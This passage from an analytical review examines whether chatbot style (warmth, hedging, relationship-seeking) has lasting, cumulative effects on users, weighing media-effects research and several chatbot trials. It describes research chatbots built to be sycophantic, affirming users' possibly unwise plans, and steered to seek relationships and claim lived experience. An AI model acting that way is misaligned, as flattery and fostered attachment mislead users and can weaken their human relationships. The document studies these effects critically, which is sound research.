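Even if the correlation were entirely causal, we could not determine ρ from it. Heavy viewers might have reached a ceiling in childhood, or they might still be drifting a little further every year. A survey taken at one time would give the same .107 in both cases.

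Experiments with repeated sessions avoid some of these problems. Rossmann and Brosius describe one in which schoolchildren watched edited German talk shows about homosexuality, sexual crossover and body piercing, while a control group watched extracts on other subjects. A week after the last session, the children who had seen the programmes about homosexuality overestimated the proportion of homosexuals in the population and had more liberal attitudes. Researchers could estimate β and ρ directly with the same design by varying the number of sessions or the delay before the final questions. However, participants have to keep coming back to watch things they may not enjoy, and many drop out.

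### Experiments on persistence and repetition

Few media researchers have followed effects over long periods. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021) reviewed 131 articles from five leading journals on cultivation, framing (how the presentation of an issue affects opinions) and agenda-setting (how coverage affects which issues people find important). Long-term effects were a main question in only 15 percent of them. Only 13 percent of the 31 cultivation articles took measurements over time, even though cultivation theory is about the effects of years of viewing. A third of the framing articles did, but typically over days or weeks.

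*The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time* (2015) reports an experiment with 296 participants. Some read the same news frame four times, at the start and again after one day, one week and two weeks, while a control group read it once. In Communication Currents, a magazine of the US National Communication Association, the researchers write that repetition strengthened the effect of a negative article but not of a positive one. The effects of repetition were still detectable four weeks after the last reading.

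This is evidence that repetition can make an effect larger and more durable, but only for some messages. The sample was also small. Even with just two groups of 148, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.33 SD. It could have missed an increase of half that size in the positive article's effect.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) used much larger samples. Its first experiment began with 7,393 Americans, who each read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. The researchers surveyed them three times, a week apart, and combined their answers into one measure of attitudes to marijuana policy.

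Right after reading, people given the Fox article were 0.139 SD more conservative on the issue than those who read about groceries. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.274, so the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The effect was about the same a week later and 0.217 SD in the third survey. Chance could easily explain the apparent growth. These participants had also chosen another article to read in the second survey, which could have reinforced or offset the effect of the first. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

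Two further experiments, with 3,816 and 3,367 people, were about breaking up large technology companies and included no second exposure. After an MSNBC video, people wanted to break up 0.485 more companies than the control group, and a week later the difference was 0.229, or 47 percent of the original. A Fox video shifted a broader measure of attitudes by 0.182 SD at first and 0.100 SD a week later, or 55 percent of the original, though the later figure could be due to chance. In the text version, the effect of Fox articles had almost disappeared after a week, while the effect of MSNBC articles on the number of companies had not shrunk.

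These results allow a rough guess at ρ. If half of an effect survives for a week, about 91 percent survives from one day to the next, and the effect of daily exposure can build to nearly 11 times that of a single day. If only half survived each night, less than 1 percent would be left after a week. The cases where Baum and colleagues found persistence are therefore evidence against very rapid fading, at least for political attitudes. They show that effects can accumulate, provided that later exposures add about as much as the first.

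The researchers tried to test that proviso in their first experiment but failed. Only 1,194 people got randomly chosen articles in both of the first two surveys, and they were spread over nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. The resulting confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of one.

Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people an adequate experiment would need. They assumed, generously, that a second article would add as much as the first. With all nine combinations, the Fox comparison would need 33,083 people. Dropping the combinations that don't bear on accumulation would reduce this to 18,379. Studying Fox alone, with three groups, would reduce it to 11,028. They concluded that a test of accumulation would need an unrealistic number of people.

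That works out at nearly 3,700 people per group. The formula given earlier requires only about 810 for an additional effect of 0.139 SD, but this is still more than five times the size of their largest group. If the second article added only half as much as the first, which is closer to what Baum and colleagues expect, the formula would require about 3,250.

Their pessimism applies to experiments that compare two exposures with one. Comparing many exposures with one can require far fewer people. In the invented case with ρ at 0.95, the second session adds 0.0095 SD, and detecting it would take about 174,000 people per group. The difference between 100 sessions and one is 0.189 SD, which would take about 440 people per group to detect. Few people would read 100 articles about marijuana for a study, but many already talk to a chatbot every day. The harder problem is keeping them in the study,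 since Baum and colleagues lost 39 percent of their participants in two weeks.

### Levelling off and long-time users

The public worries a great deal about the media, while most studies find small effects. In *On the stabilization of media effects after repeated exposure* (2026), the communication researcher Susanne Baumgartner draws on established theories from psychology and communication science to explain this gap. She argues that media effects level off after repeated exposure, so they occur only during "effect-sensitive periods", and researchers who look at other times may find nothing. This implies that a small measured effect can mean either that the medium has little effect or that its effect levelled off before the study began.

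An effect can level off because forgetting eventually cancels out the gains, as in the model above, or because people respond less to each new session, even if they forget nothing. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* describes this second pattern for new topics, on which people have no opinion yet. The first messages have a strong influence, and later ones add less and less as beliefs settle. The review also cites the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who argued that repetition at first helps people take in a message but later bores or irritates them, so that they start to argue against it.

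These explanations can produce the same curve. Suppose nothing fades, but each session adds 5 percent less than the one before, starting from 0.01 SD. The effect is then 0.128 SD after 20 sessions and approaches 0.2 SD, the same as if every session added 0.01 SD and 5 percent faded overnight. The two cases differ only after people stop having sessions, when the effect lasts in the first case and fades in the second. The table shows how much each group would change during a 20-day trial, in SD, if long-time users have already had 100 sessions.

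| Participants | Forgetting cancels the gains | Gains shrink and nothing fades |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who start daily use | +0.128 | +0.128 |
| Long-time users who continue | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Long-time users who stop | −0.128 | 0 |

A researcher who followed long-time users for 20 days would find almost no change in either case, even though the chatbot's style had already shifted them by 0.2 SD. If forgetting holds the effect at its ceiling, randomly assigning some of these users to stop using the chatbot would reveal it. The difference between those who stop and those who continue would be 0.128 SD, the same as between newcomers and non-users. If the earlier changes are permanent, stopping would change nothing, and only a study of newcomers could detect the effect.

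Many people who could take part in a trial today have used chatbots for years, and that exposure may limit how far the trial can change them. Baum and colleagues mention the same concern about political news, where people's earlier exposure may limit the effect of a new article. If a trial gives experienced users a chatbot with a familiar style and finds no change, the style may still have affected them before the trial began. The result can show only that a few more weeks of the same style add little, which is useful to a company that plans to leave its chatbot as it is.

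Lack of change can be an effect. Long (2023) argues that researchers should design studies to find out whether people stay the same in spite of communication or because of it. *Belief maintenance as a media effect*, by Shehata, Thomas and colleagues, treats the maintenance of existing beliefs as a distinct outcome that researchers still understand poorly. If a long-time user's emails contain the same number of hedges every month, the user may simply write that way, or daily chatbot use may maintain the habit, in which case the emails would become blunter if the use stopped.

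Asking people to give up chatbots for a month would distinguish between these possibilities, but it would also remove the advice and information they get from chatbots. A cleaner test would let everyone keep a chatbot and change its style for a randomly chosen half. If old habits fade, the two groups will diverge, even if the familiar style has already had its full effect on both. The new style may also start another period in which people are especially sensitive to style. If so, the weeks after a company changes its chatbot's default style would be a good time to detect the effect, but measurements from those weeks would not reliably predict its size over the following year.

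The effect of each exposure can also grow with repetition. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* sets out eight patterns, including one in which firmly held beliefs resist contrary messages at first and give way only after many repetitions. If style worked the same way, estimates from the first weeks of a trial would understate the effect of each later session, and a model with constant β and ρ would predict a ceiling that is far too low. Researchers therefore need to measure at several points, including after the exposure ends, to find out which curve the effect follows.

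### From content to style

Most of this research concerns content. Participants read arguments about marijuana or saw a lot of crime on television, and researchers then asked what they believed. Very little of it covers the effects of hearing many different things in the same style. The findings would apply to chatbot style only if its effects outlasted each conversation and added up across unrelated topics, such as a recipe, a tax question and a quarrel with a sister.

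There is reason to expect the effects of style to fade faster than those of content. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* draws on Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which holds that beliefs last longer when people think carefully about an argument than when they rely on simple cues. The friendliness of a reply is often such a cue, so the extra trust it creates may fade quickly (a low ρ) even if the advice has a lasting effect.

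Talking to other people may also make the effect fade faster. Baum and colleagues note that persuasion can be short-lived when people are likely to meet conflicting information in everyday life. Someone who uses a cautious, effusive chatbot also hears from blunt colleagues and distracted friends, and these conversations may pull the user's style back. Someone who works alone and talks mainly to a chatbot would then have a higher ρ than someone in a busy office, and reporting only a trial's average would hide this difference.

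Other considerations suggest that the effects of chatbot style add up. Rossmann and Brosius suspect that the more uniform a message is, the less exposure people need before it affects them. News coverage of one issue comes and goes, but a chatbot can use the same tone and sentence structures in every reply. The 2021 review also distinguishes between impressions of a particular story, which fade quickly, and general expectations about the world, which are harder to change but last much longer. A user will soon forget how warmly a chatbot explained a recipe, but hundreds of such replies might have a lasting effect on what the user expects of other people.

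Some possible effects of style don't involve beliefs. A person can pick up a phrase without agreeing with anything, so theories about how people weigh arguments are little help in predicting how long the phrase will stay. There is also no reason to expect word choice, loneliness and trust to share one β and one ρ. Use of a word might rise over a few exposures and then level off, while attachment grows for months. The warmth that pleased a user in the first week might go unnoticed by the fourth. To predict the effect of a year's exposure, researchers first have to estimate a separate curve for each outcome, with the content held fixed.

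## What single-session experiments show and what they miss

A single-session experiment gives the first point on each of these curves. Participants typically talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and researchers then measure how satisfied the participants are, whether they accept the chatbot's answers, or how they write.

### Warmth, directness and hedging

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 470 American adults eight minutes to find an embassy on the map of an invented city. They randomly assigned each participant to get help from a friendly version of a chatbot called NAVI, a direct version, or written instructions with no chatbot. Both versions of NAVI ran on GPT-4.1 and described the same route.

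People who used the friendly version gave the conversation an average satisfaction score of 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct version, a difference of 0.36 SD. They also found the embassy more often, 76 percent of the time against 62 percent. However, the people with written instructions did best, and users found the two versions about equally natural and helpful.

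Tone may not explain the difference in success. The friendly version's system prompt included instructions to go through the directions again if the user got confused and to give local tips. The direct version's prompt ruled out suggesting any clarification. A lost participant could therefore get more help from the friendly version, and that help is a difference in content.

Derner and colleagues also looked for accommodation, the tendency of speakers to shift their language towards their partner's. The friendly version wrote longer messages with more positive words, but its users' messages were neither longer nor clearly more positive. The researchers also found no convergence on a measure of style that ignores topic. With about 156 people per version, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.32 SD, so it could have missed weaker accommodation.

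A finer analysis did find correlations between participants' word usage and NAVI's in 15 of 37 word categories, including 0.39 for numbers and 0.31 for personal pronouns. The correlation for conjunctions, also among the 15, was negative. Derner and colleagues caution that the task itself calls for numbers and route words. Participants may also have influenced NAVI, since someone who asks "How many blocks?" gets a number in reply.

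*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) controlled content more tightly. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The researchers generated the neutral answers first, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" Participants noticed the difference, rating the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral version seemed fairly warm.

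When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer. Someone who would otherwise accept a wrong answer half the time would accept it about 67 percent of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 for the odds ratio.

Yazan and colleagues treat this as an effect on wrong answers only, because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). But the two estimates are nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, so warmth may make people more willing to accept any answer. The analysis also adjusts for trust in chatbots, which participants reported at the end. If the warm style had already raised their trust, the adjustment removed part of the style's effect.

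Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked other sources. Habit seemed to matter much more, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Such habits presumably form over months or years, and a study of six questions would not detect a style that slowly weakened them.

Hedging could affect reliance more directly than warmth, because a hedge is a signal to be careful. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affected people answering medical questions. According to Yazan and colleagues, people with access to the AI checked other sources less and answered less accurately than people without it. Searching the web reduced blind agreement but did not close the gap.

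Such hedges are content as well as style. A cleaner test would add hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so that the hedges were unrelated to which answers were right. Any change in agreement would then come from the wording.

### Length and wording in people's own text

The most striking claim of immediate carry-over comes from an experiment at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia. Participants wrote a Facebook Marketplace listing, saw one by ChatGPT and then wrote another. Klebanov (2025), in *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak*, gives the average length as 33 characters before and 87 after. Briefly's *The Great Language Flattening*, an extract from a report in The Atlantic, gives 32.7 and 87 words. Words are more plausible, because 33 characters is about six words. Jeremy Nguyen, who ran the experiment, told The Atlantic that the team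 had not asked participants to improve their listing or to write more like GPT.

A near tripling in length is a large change, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that ChatGPT's style caused it. People may write more on a second attempt anyway, or take any long example as a sign of what the researchers want. ChatGPT's listing may also have reminded them to mention the item's size and condition, in which case the extra length came from the listing's content rather than from its style.

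Two more groups would help separate these explanations. One would write twice without seeing an example, and the other would see a human-written listing as long as ChatGPT's. Researchers could also vary who participants are told wrote the example. Tech Policy Lab's *AI impact on language is growing, Faculty Associate says* (2025) reports the linguist Emily Bender's view that people pick up patterns especially from sources they hold in high esteem. If she is right, the same listing should influence people more when they admire its supposed author.

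NAVI's longer messages had no such effect on its users, perhaps because a set of directions doesn't show users how to word a question like "Which church?", while a ChatGPT listing is a finished example of the text a participant is about to write.

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people wrote answers to analysis and synthesis tasks with and without AI suggestions. When they had seen a suggestion, their answers were closer to it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, but not consistently closer in meaning. The effects were strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer and weaker when it was an outline. *Reactive Writers* (2026), by contrast, found that content carried over. Topics that an AI suggested during co-writing also appeared more often in the parts people wrote themselves, although the writers felt in control of the text.

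Any two texts on the same topic share some words, so researchers need to know how much overlap to expect without any influence. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) offers a way to estimate this. In the study, 200 American participants gave advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Everyone wrote their advice in an editor that blocked pasting.

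Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages from that person's own chatbot, and then with messages the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. The table shows how much more the advice resembled the participant's own conversation than the other participant's. The numbers in brackets are the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so they are not comparable with the effect sizes for differences between groups.

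| Chatbot | Median first reply | Extra overlap in words | Extra similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 151 words | 6.5 points (0.49) | 0.031 (0.91) |
| Claude | 191 words | 6.8 points (0.50) | 0.030 (0.57) |
| Gemini | 87 words | 5.2 points (0.41) | 0.023 (0.56) |

In a text with 40 different content words, the extra overlap amounts to two or three words. The comparison shows that the overlap doesn't come only from the dilemma, since a matched conversation would also contain "job" and "partner". It also rules out a general resemblance between the participant's vocabulary and the model's as the explanation.

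It does not rule out that the chatbot picked up the words from the participant. Someone who already cared most about the partner's feelings would probably mention them in the chat, get a reply about them and then write about them. Researchers could test this by leaving out every word the participant had typed before the chatbot used it.

The matching is also a drawback for research on style. If ChatGPT favours a certain word in all its conversations, the word appears in both the participant's own conversation and the matched one, so copying it adds nothing to the difference. The method therefore measures what people took from their particular exchange, but cancels out the effect of the recurring style that could push millions of users in one direction.

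Researchers could detect that manner by checking whether people who talked to Claude write advice closer to other people's Claude conversations than to Gemini conversations. Rahman and colleagues did a related check by mapping all the advice by meaning. The dilemma explained 81 percent of the variation on their map. Which chatbot people had used, or whether they had only read the fixed text, explained 0.6 percent. But a map of meaning could easily miss differences in tone or rhythm.

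The study also indirectly tests the effect of reply length, since Claude's first replies were more than twice as long as Gemini's. People who talked to Claude did not write significantly longer advice or chat messages than those who talked to Gemini. The study could have missed differences of less than about 40 percent, but an effect like the one in the marketplace experiment would have been obvious.

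Other effects faded quickly. On a values questionnaire after the conversation, participants gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, a shift of 0.37 to 0.51 SD compared with people who read the fixed text. The differences were close to zero by the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI. ChatGPT users' advice had also covered a narrower range of ideas, and this effect disappeared just as fast.

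If so little of an effect survives the next task, ρ is close to zero over a day and the effect can't accumulate with daily use. But these effects came from whole conversations rather than from style alone, and the copied words may last longer. Rahman and colleagues measured word overlap only in the advice that people wrote straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether people would have used those words in an email the next day.

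### Why a short session can mislead

A new style attracts attention because it is new. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, every warm answer ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants read this offer six times, while someone who asked ten questions a day would read it 300 times in a month. With repetition, people might find the offer irritating or stop noticing it. They might also grow to like a chatbot that at first seemed fake, in which case a short study would understate the effect.

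Of the 199 participants, 104 already used chatbots every day, so novelty here means the novelty of a particular style. Their daily use may already have reduced the effect. The steering trial by Kirk and colleagues included both people with a single exposure and people who took part for a month, which allows a direct comparison of first impressions with later ones.

Ratings at the moment of use are also limited because people give them before they know how things turned out. Derner and colleagues never told participants whether they had found the right building, and those who found it were not significantly more satisfied than those who did not. A real tourist would soon find out, and over months, satisfaction with a chatbot would come to depend partly on whether its advice worked. A friendly tone might then count for less.

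Users' ratings of a chatbot are also a poor guide to which users are changing. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate their chatbot on seven measures, including trust, likeability and intelligence. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in how far participants' values had shifted, an amount that could be due to chance.

Assigned tasks create conditions that rarely occur in ordinary use. Yazan and colleagues chose questions that are difficult for chatbots and made half the answers wrong. This let them study errors, but the error rate also determines how a change in agreement affects accuracy. Suppose hedges make people 10 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and a third of those who turn away from a wrong answer find the right one. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, hedging lowers people's accuracy by 3.3 points.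 If it is wrong a tenth of the time, hedging lowers accuracy by 8.7 points. Hedging reduces acceptance equally in both cases, but the experiment would understate the harm of needless hedging by a reliable chatbot.

The tasks also fix the subject of the conversation. A participant asked to find an imaginary embassy is unlikely to bring up a divorce, so such a session can't show whether warmth draws people into more personal conversations over time. Rahman and colleagues likewise had participants advise strangers, and they suggest that people discussing their own dilemmas might have longer exchanges and be influenced more lastingly.

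Some outcomes can hardly change in an hour. A person's loneliness depends on friendships that take months to form or fade, and a questionnaire at the end of a session mostly measures mood. Writing habits could shift sooner, but a session produces too little text to measure them well. Among the five imaginary writers in the first section, an effect of 0.7 SD was a rise of only four hedges per 1,000 words, from 10 to 14.

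In a 100-word sample, the average writer would use one hedge, and chance alone would make this count vary by about one. The standard deviation (SD) across people would be about 1.15 hedges, so the rise from 1 to 1.4 would look like an effect of only 0.35 SD. Detecting it would take four times as many people as with long texts.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. This is especially likely in the marketplace experiment, because someone who writes a listing, sees ChatGPT's version and then has to write another can easily infer that the new one should resemble ChatGPT's. Yazan and colleagues asked after every question which answer the chatbot had chosen, and had participants install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited. Some of the 82 people who checked all six questions may have been more careful than usual because they knew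 about the recording.

Good design can reduce this problem. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed their interest in values only afterwards. In the NAVI experiment, each person saw one version and did not know that another existed, so participants would have found it hard to guess that friendliness was being studied.

### What short experiments can rule out

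Despite these weaknesses, a short experiment is the cleanest way to control style. Yazan and colleagues could inspect every opening answer before anyone saw it, and each warm answer was a rewrite of a neutral one. Researchers can't do this over months of live conversation. Few participants drop out of short studies, too. All 200 participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues completed every values questionnaire.

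With that control, the experiment can test whether people strongly and automatically copy a chatbot's friendliness as soon as they start talking to it. If they did, users of the friendly NAVI should have written in a noticeably friendlier way. They didn't, which is good evidence against strong, immediate mirroring in brief, practical exchanges. Derner and colleagues note that adaptation may require repeated exposure or a richer history of interaction. Their experiment leaves that possibility open, because a short study can reject only explanations that predict a quick effect.

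Even so, many explanations predict an effect within a single session. The marketplace result would mean something different if a long listing written by a human had the same effect as one written by ChatGPT. A single-session experiment with the right comparison group could settle whether it does before anyone spent a year following people's emails.

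## Trials that lasted weeks

A first reaction to a chatbot can grow, fade or reverse, and finding out which requires keeping the same people talking to the same chatbot. Four research teams have done this for three or four weeks. None varied style alone, so their trials are better evidence about the effects of repetition than about those of style.

### Five doses over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues built their steering vector for the most informative of these trials. In spring 2025 they recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the language model Llama 3.1, with about 400 people per version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, up to 21 sessions. At a multiplier (λ) of −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it was warmest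 and most sociable. The other two versions were at −0.5 and 0.5.

The researchers also randomized the topic and the chatbot's memory. Half of the participants talked about their emotional lives, and the other half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later.

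Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for each completed week, which kept people in the trial. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91 percent reached the final session, whereas Baum and colleagues lost 39 percent of their participants in two weeks. Because of the payment, the trial's high attendance doesn't show who would have come back unpaid.

### Less liking, continued wanting

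After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. The main comparison was between the two relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) and the two relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions scored 7.4 points higher for engagement and 5.4 points higher for likeability. For helpfulness, the difference was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

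The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. About half of the fall came from habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, as ratings of these versions dropped by 0.17 points per session. The other half came from people growing to like the cooler versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. A single-session experiment would have shown the 11-point advantage but neither trend.

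Together, the two trends closed the gap by 0.36 points per session. At that rate, the remaining advantage would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, or two and a half weeks. However, Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings, so their fit can't show whether the advantage was falling to zero or levelling off at 3 points.

People seem to tire of appealing topics as well as an appealing chatbot manner. Emotional conversations started out 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session.

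Enjoying a chatbot is different from wanting to go back to it. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep returning to a game that has stopped being fun.

The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of the relationship-seeking versions rated it 6.0 points higher. They also felt better understood, by 10.3 points, and relied on the chatbot slightly more, by 2.7 points. Over the month, sadness rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points per week. Both trends were steeper at higher doses.

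The rise in sadness is weak evidence that attachment was growing, because it came mainly in the last week, when the statement changed. In the first three weeks the statement referred to a weekend's break from the chatbot, but in the fourth it referred to losing the chatbot for good. People could therefore have agreed with it more strongly without having become more attached. The change in wording could also explain the steeper rise at higher doses, if people who were already more attached minded the permanent loss more. The trial gives good evidence that relationship-seeking creates attachment, but weaker evidence that attachment keeps growing.

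The results for individuals have the same problem. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder about stopping. They estimated that for every 23 users, relationship-seeking versions produced one more such person than relationship-avoiding ones. They classified people only by the direction of their trends, so this group may include people whose feelings hardly changed.

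### The most effective dose was moderate

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a λ of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. Very emotional replies may put people off in the same way. A trial with only two versions, at 0 and 1, would have missed the larger effects at 0.5.

Commercial chatbots seem to be close to that moderate dose. The researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28. In an earlier test, one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points, so at the same pace the median would reach a λ of 0.5 in about seven months. This estimate is rough, partly because the prompts came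 from the set used to test the steering vector and may invite more friendliness than ordinary requests do.

### After one session and after four weeks

Two outcomes changed only in the study with repeated sessions. The table shows the differences between users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | One session, final survey a month later | Four weeks of sessions, survey at the end |
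|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

When one effect is significant and another isn't, the difference between them may not be significant. The published intervals and p-values imply that the gap between the two effects is at least 1.9 standard errors for companionship and at least 2.2 for consciousness. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the gap is clearer for consciousness than for companionship.

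Each study used random assignment to estimate the effect of relationship-seeking, but participants were not randomly assigned between the studies. People who sign up for four weeks of conversations may differ from those who sign up for one session, even if both groups come from the same pool, and this could affect comparisons between the studies.

The timing of the surveys is also a problem. People in the longer study answered right after their last conversation, while the others answered a month after their only one. The gap could therefore reflect how recently people were exposed, as well as how often.

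Under the earlier model of accumulation, the results in the table fit two very different cases. Suppose one conversation raises the wish for companionship by 2.9 points and half of the effect fades each day. The effect is then 5.8 points after 20 daily sessions, and a single session leaves nothing after a month. If one conversation instead adds 0.45 points and 5 percent fades each day, 20 sessions still produce an effect of 5.8 points, and a single session leaves 0.1 points after a month. The first effect nearly reaches its ceiling within a week, while the second builds up for months. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask the single-session group the same questions right after the conversation.

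One measure avoids the timing problem because both groups took it straight after a conversation. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. In the longer study, 44 percent chose to say goodbye. The odds were about half as high after a single session, which implies a share of about 28 percent. The strength of the AI's relationship-seeking affected the choice only in the longer study, and the pattern was irregular, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. People may have become attached through repeated conversations, or they may simply feel that a month's acquaintance calls for a goodbye.

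### No detectable effect on health

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). The friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

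These estimates are precise because the researchers could adjust for each person's health before the trial. Without that adjustment, two groups of about 730 people would give an interval of roughly ±0.10 SD, and halving it would take four times as many people. The trial rules out large effects on emotional health within a month, but it does not quite rule out the 0.05 SD shift considered in the first section, which could matter across a billion users.

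People who discussed their emotional lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. The policy group was better off than the single-session group, and the emotional group was no worse off. The comparisons with the single-session group were not randomized, but they suggest that people who talked about their feelings missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

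### How much of this is style?

Besides warmth, the steering vector increased self-disclosure, claims of lived experience and agreement with the user, all of which count as content. They probably matter more for some outcomes than for others.

Belief in AI consciousness is the hardest outcome to attribute to style. A chatbot that replies "I was nervous my first time too" is claiming to have feelings. If people who read many such replies come to think AI is conscious, they may simply have believed the claims. To test for an effect of style, researchers would need a warm chatbot that never claims to have an inner life.

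The results for engagement are more likely to involve style, because people rated the versions about equally helpful. This suggests that the replies had similar practical value, although a helpfulness rating is a crude check on content. Agreement alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because it rose steadily with λ while engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5. Something else must have put people off at the highest dose, possibly the tone or the claims of lived experience.

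A chatbot's manner can also affect what people believe about its abilities. Participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations still rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points higher for personalization.

### A trial that varied stance

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of agreement from that of tone with a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot (which affirmed the user's views and reasoning), a neutral one, a challenging one, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

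Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user's plan might be unwise, so that a chatbot could do harm by agreeing. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

People were generally more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to the chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent no less time with other people.

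With about 340 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 SD, so both effects are close to the smallest the trial could reliably detect. Estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too large. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, not one of the four primary ones. People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly comparisons can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

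The trial offers little evidence of slow accumulation. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures participants completed after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew, and it grew faster with the sycophantic version.

In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 participants had a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic group expected to need more effort to be understood by someone close to them than the neutral group did (d = 0.18). This effect is about as large as those found after three weeks, though the outcomes measured were different.

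The researchers suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but for users of the sycophantic version the gap was 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction. But the study did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and their satisfaction.

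### What the two trials reveal together

Chatbots given identical tone instructions can still differ in tone. GPT-4o tends to affirm users even when not told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues passed every neutral reply through a second step that removed validating language. Validating phrases are often warm, so deleting them changes tone as well as stance. The sycophantic replies did not go through this step, so any other changes it made affected only one group. The advice itself also differed, since the sycophantic chatbot's was more self-focused and showed less concern for others.

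Even so, this trial comes closer to isolating stance than the steering trial does to isolating style. It indicates that a chatbot's agreement can affect how people see their relationships within three weeks, even when the chatbot isn't instructed to be warmer. The steering vector also increased agreement, so some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues found may have come from stance.

We can't isolate the effect of style by subtracting one trial's effects from the other's, because the two trials used different models, topics, countries and questions. The steering trial's null result on social health is compatible with the fall in satisfaction, because someone can have as many friends as before and feel no lonelier, yet enjoy those friends' company slightly less.

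The second trial also does not show that tone is harmless, because it was designed to keep tone constant. Separating the effects of tone and agreement would take a trial with four chatbots: warm and agreeable, warm and neutral, cool and agreeable, and cool and neutral. If users became equally attached to the two warm versions, agreement would not be necessary for attachment.

### Voice, text and heavy use

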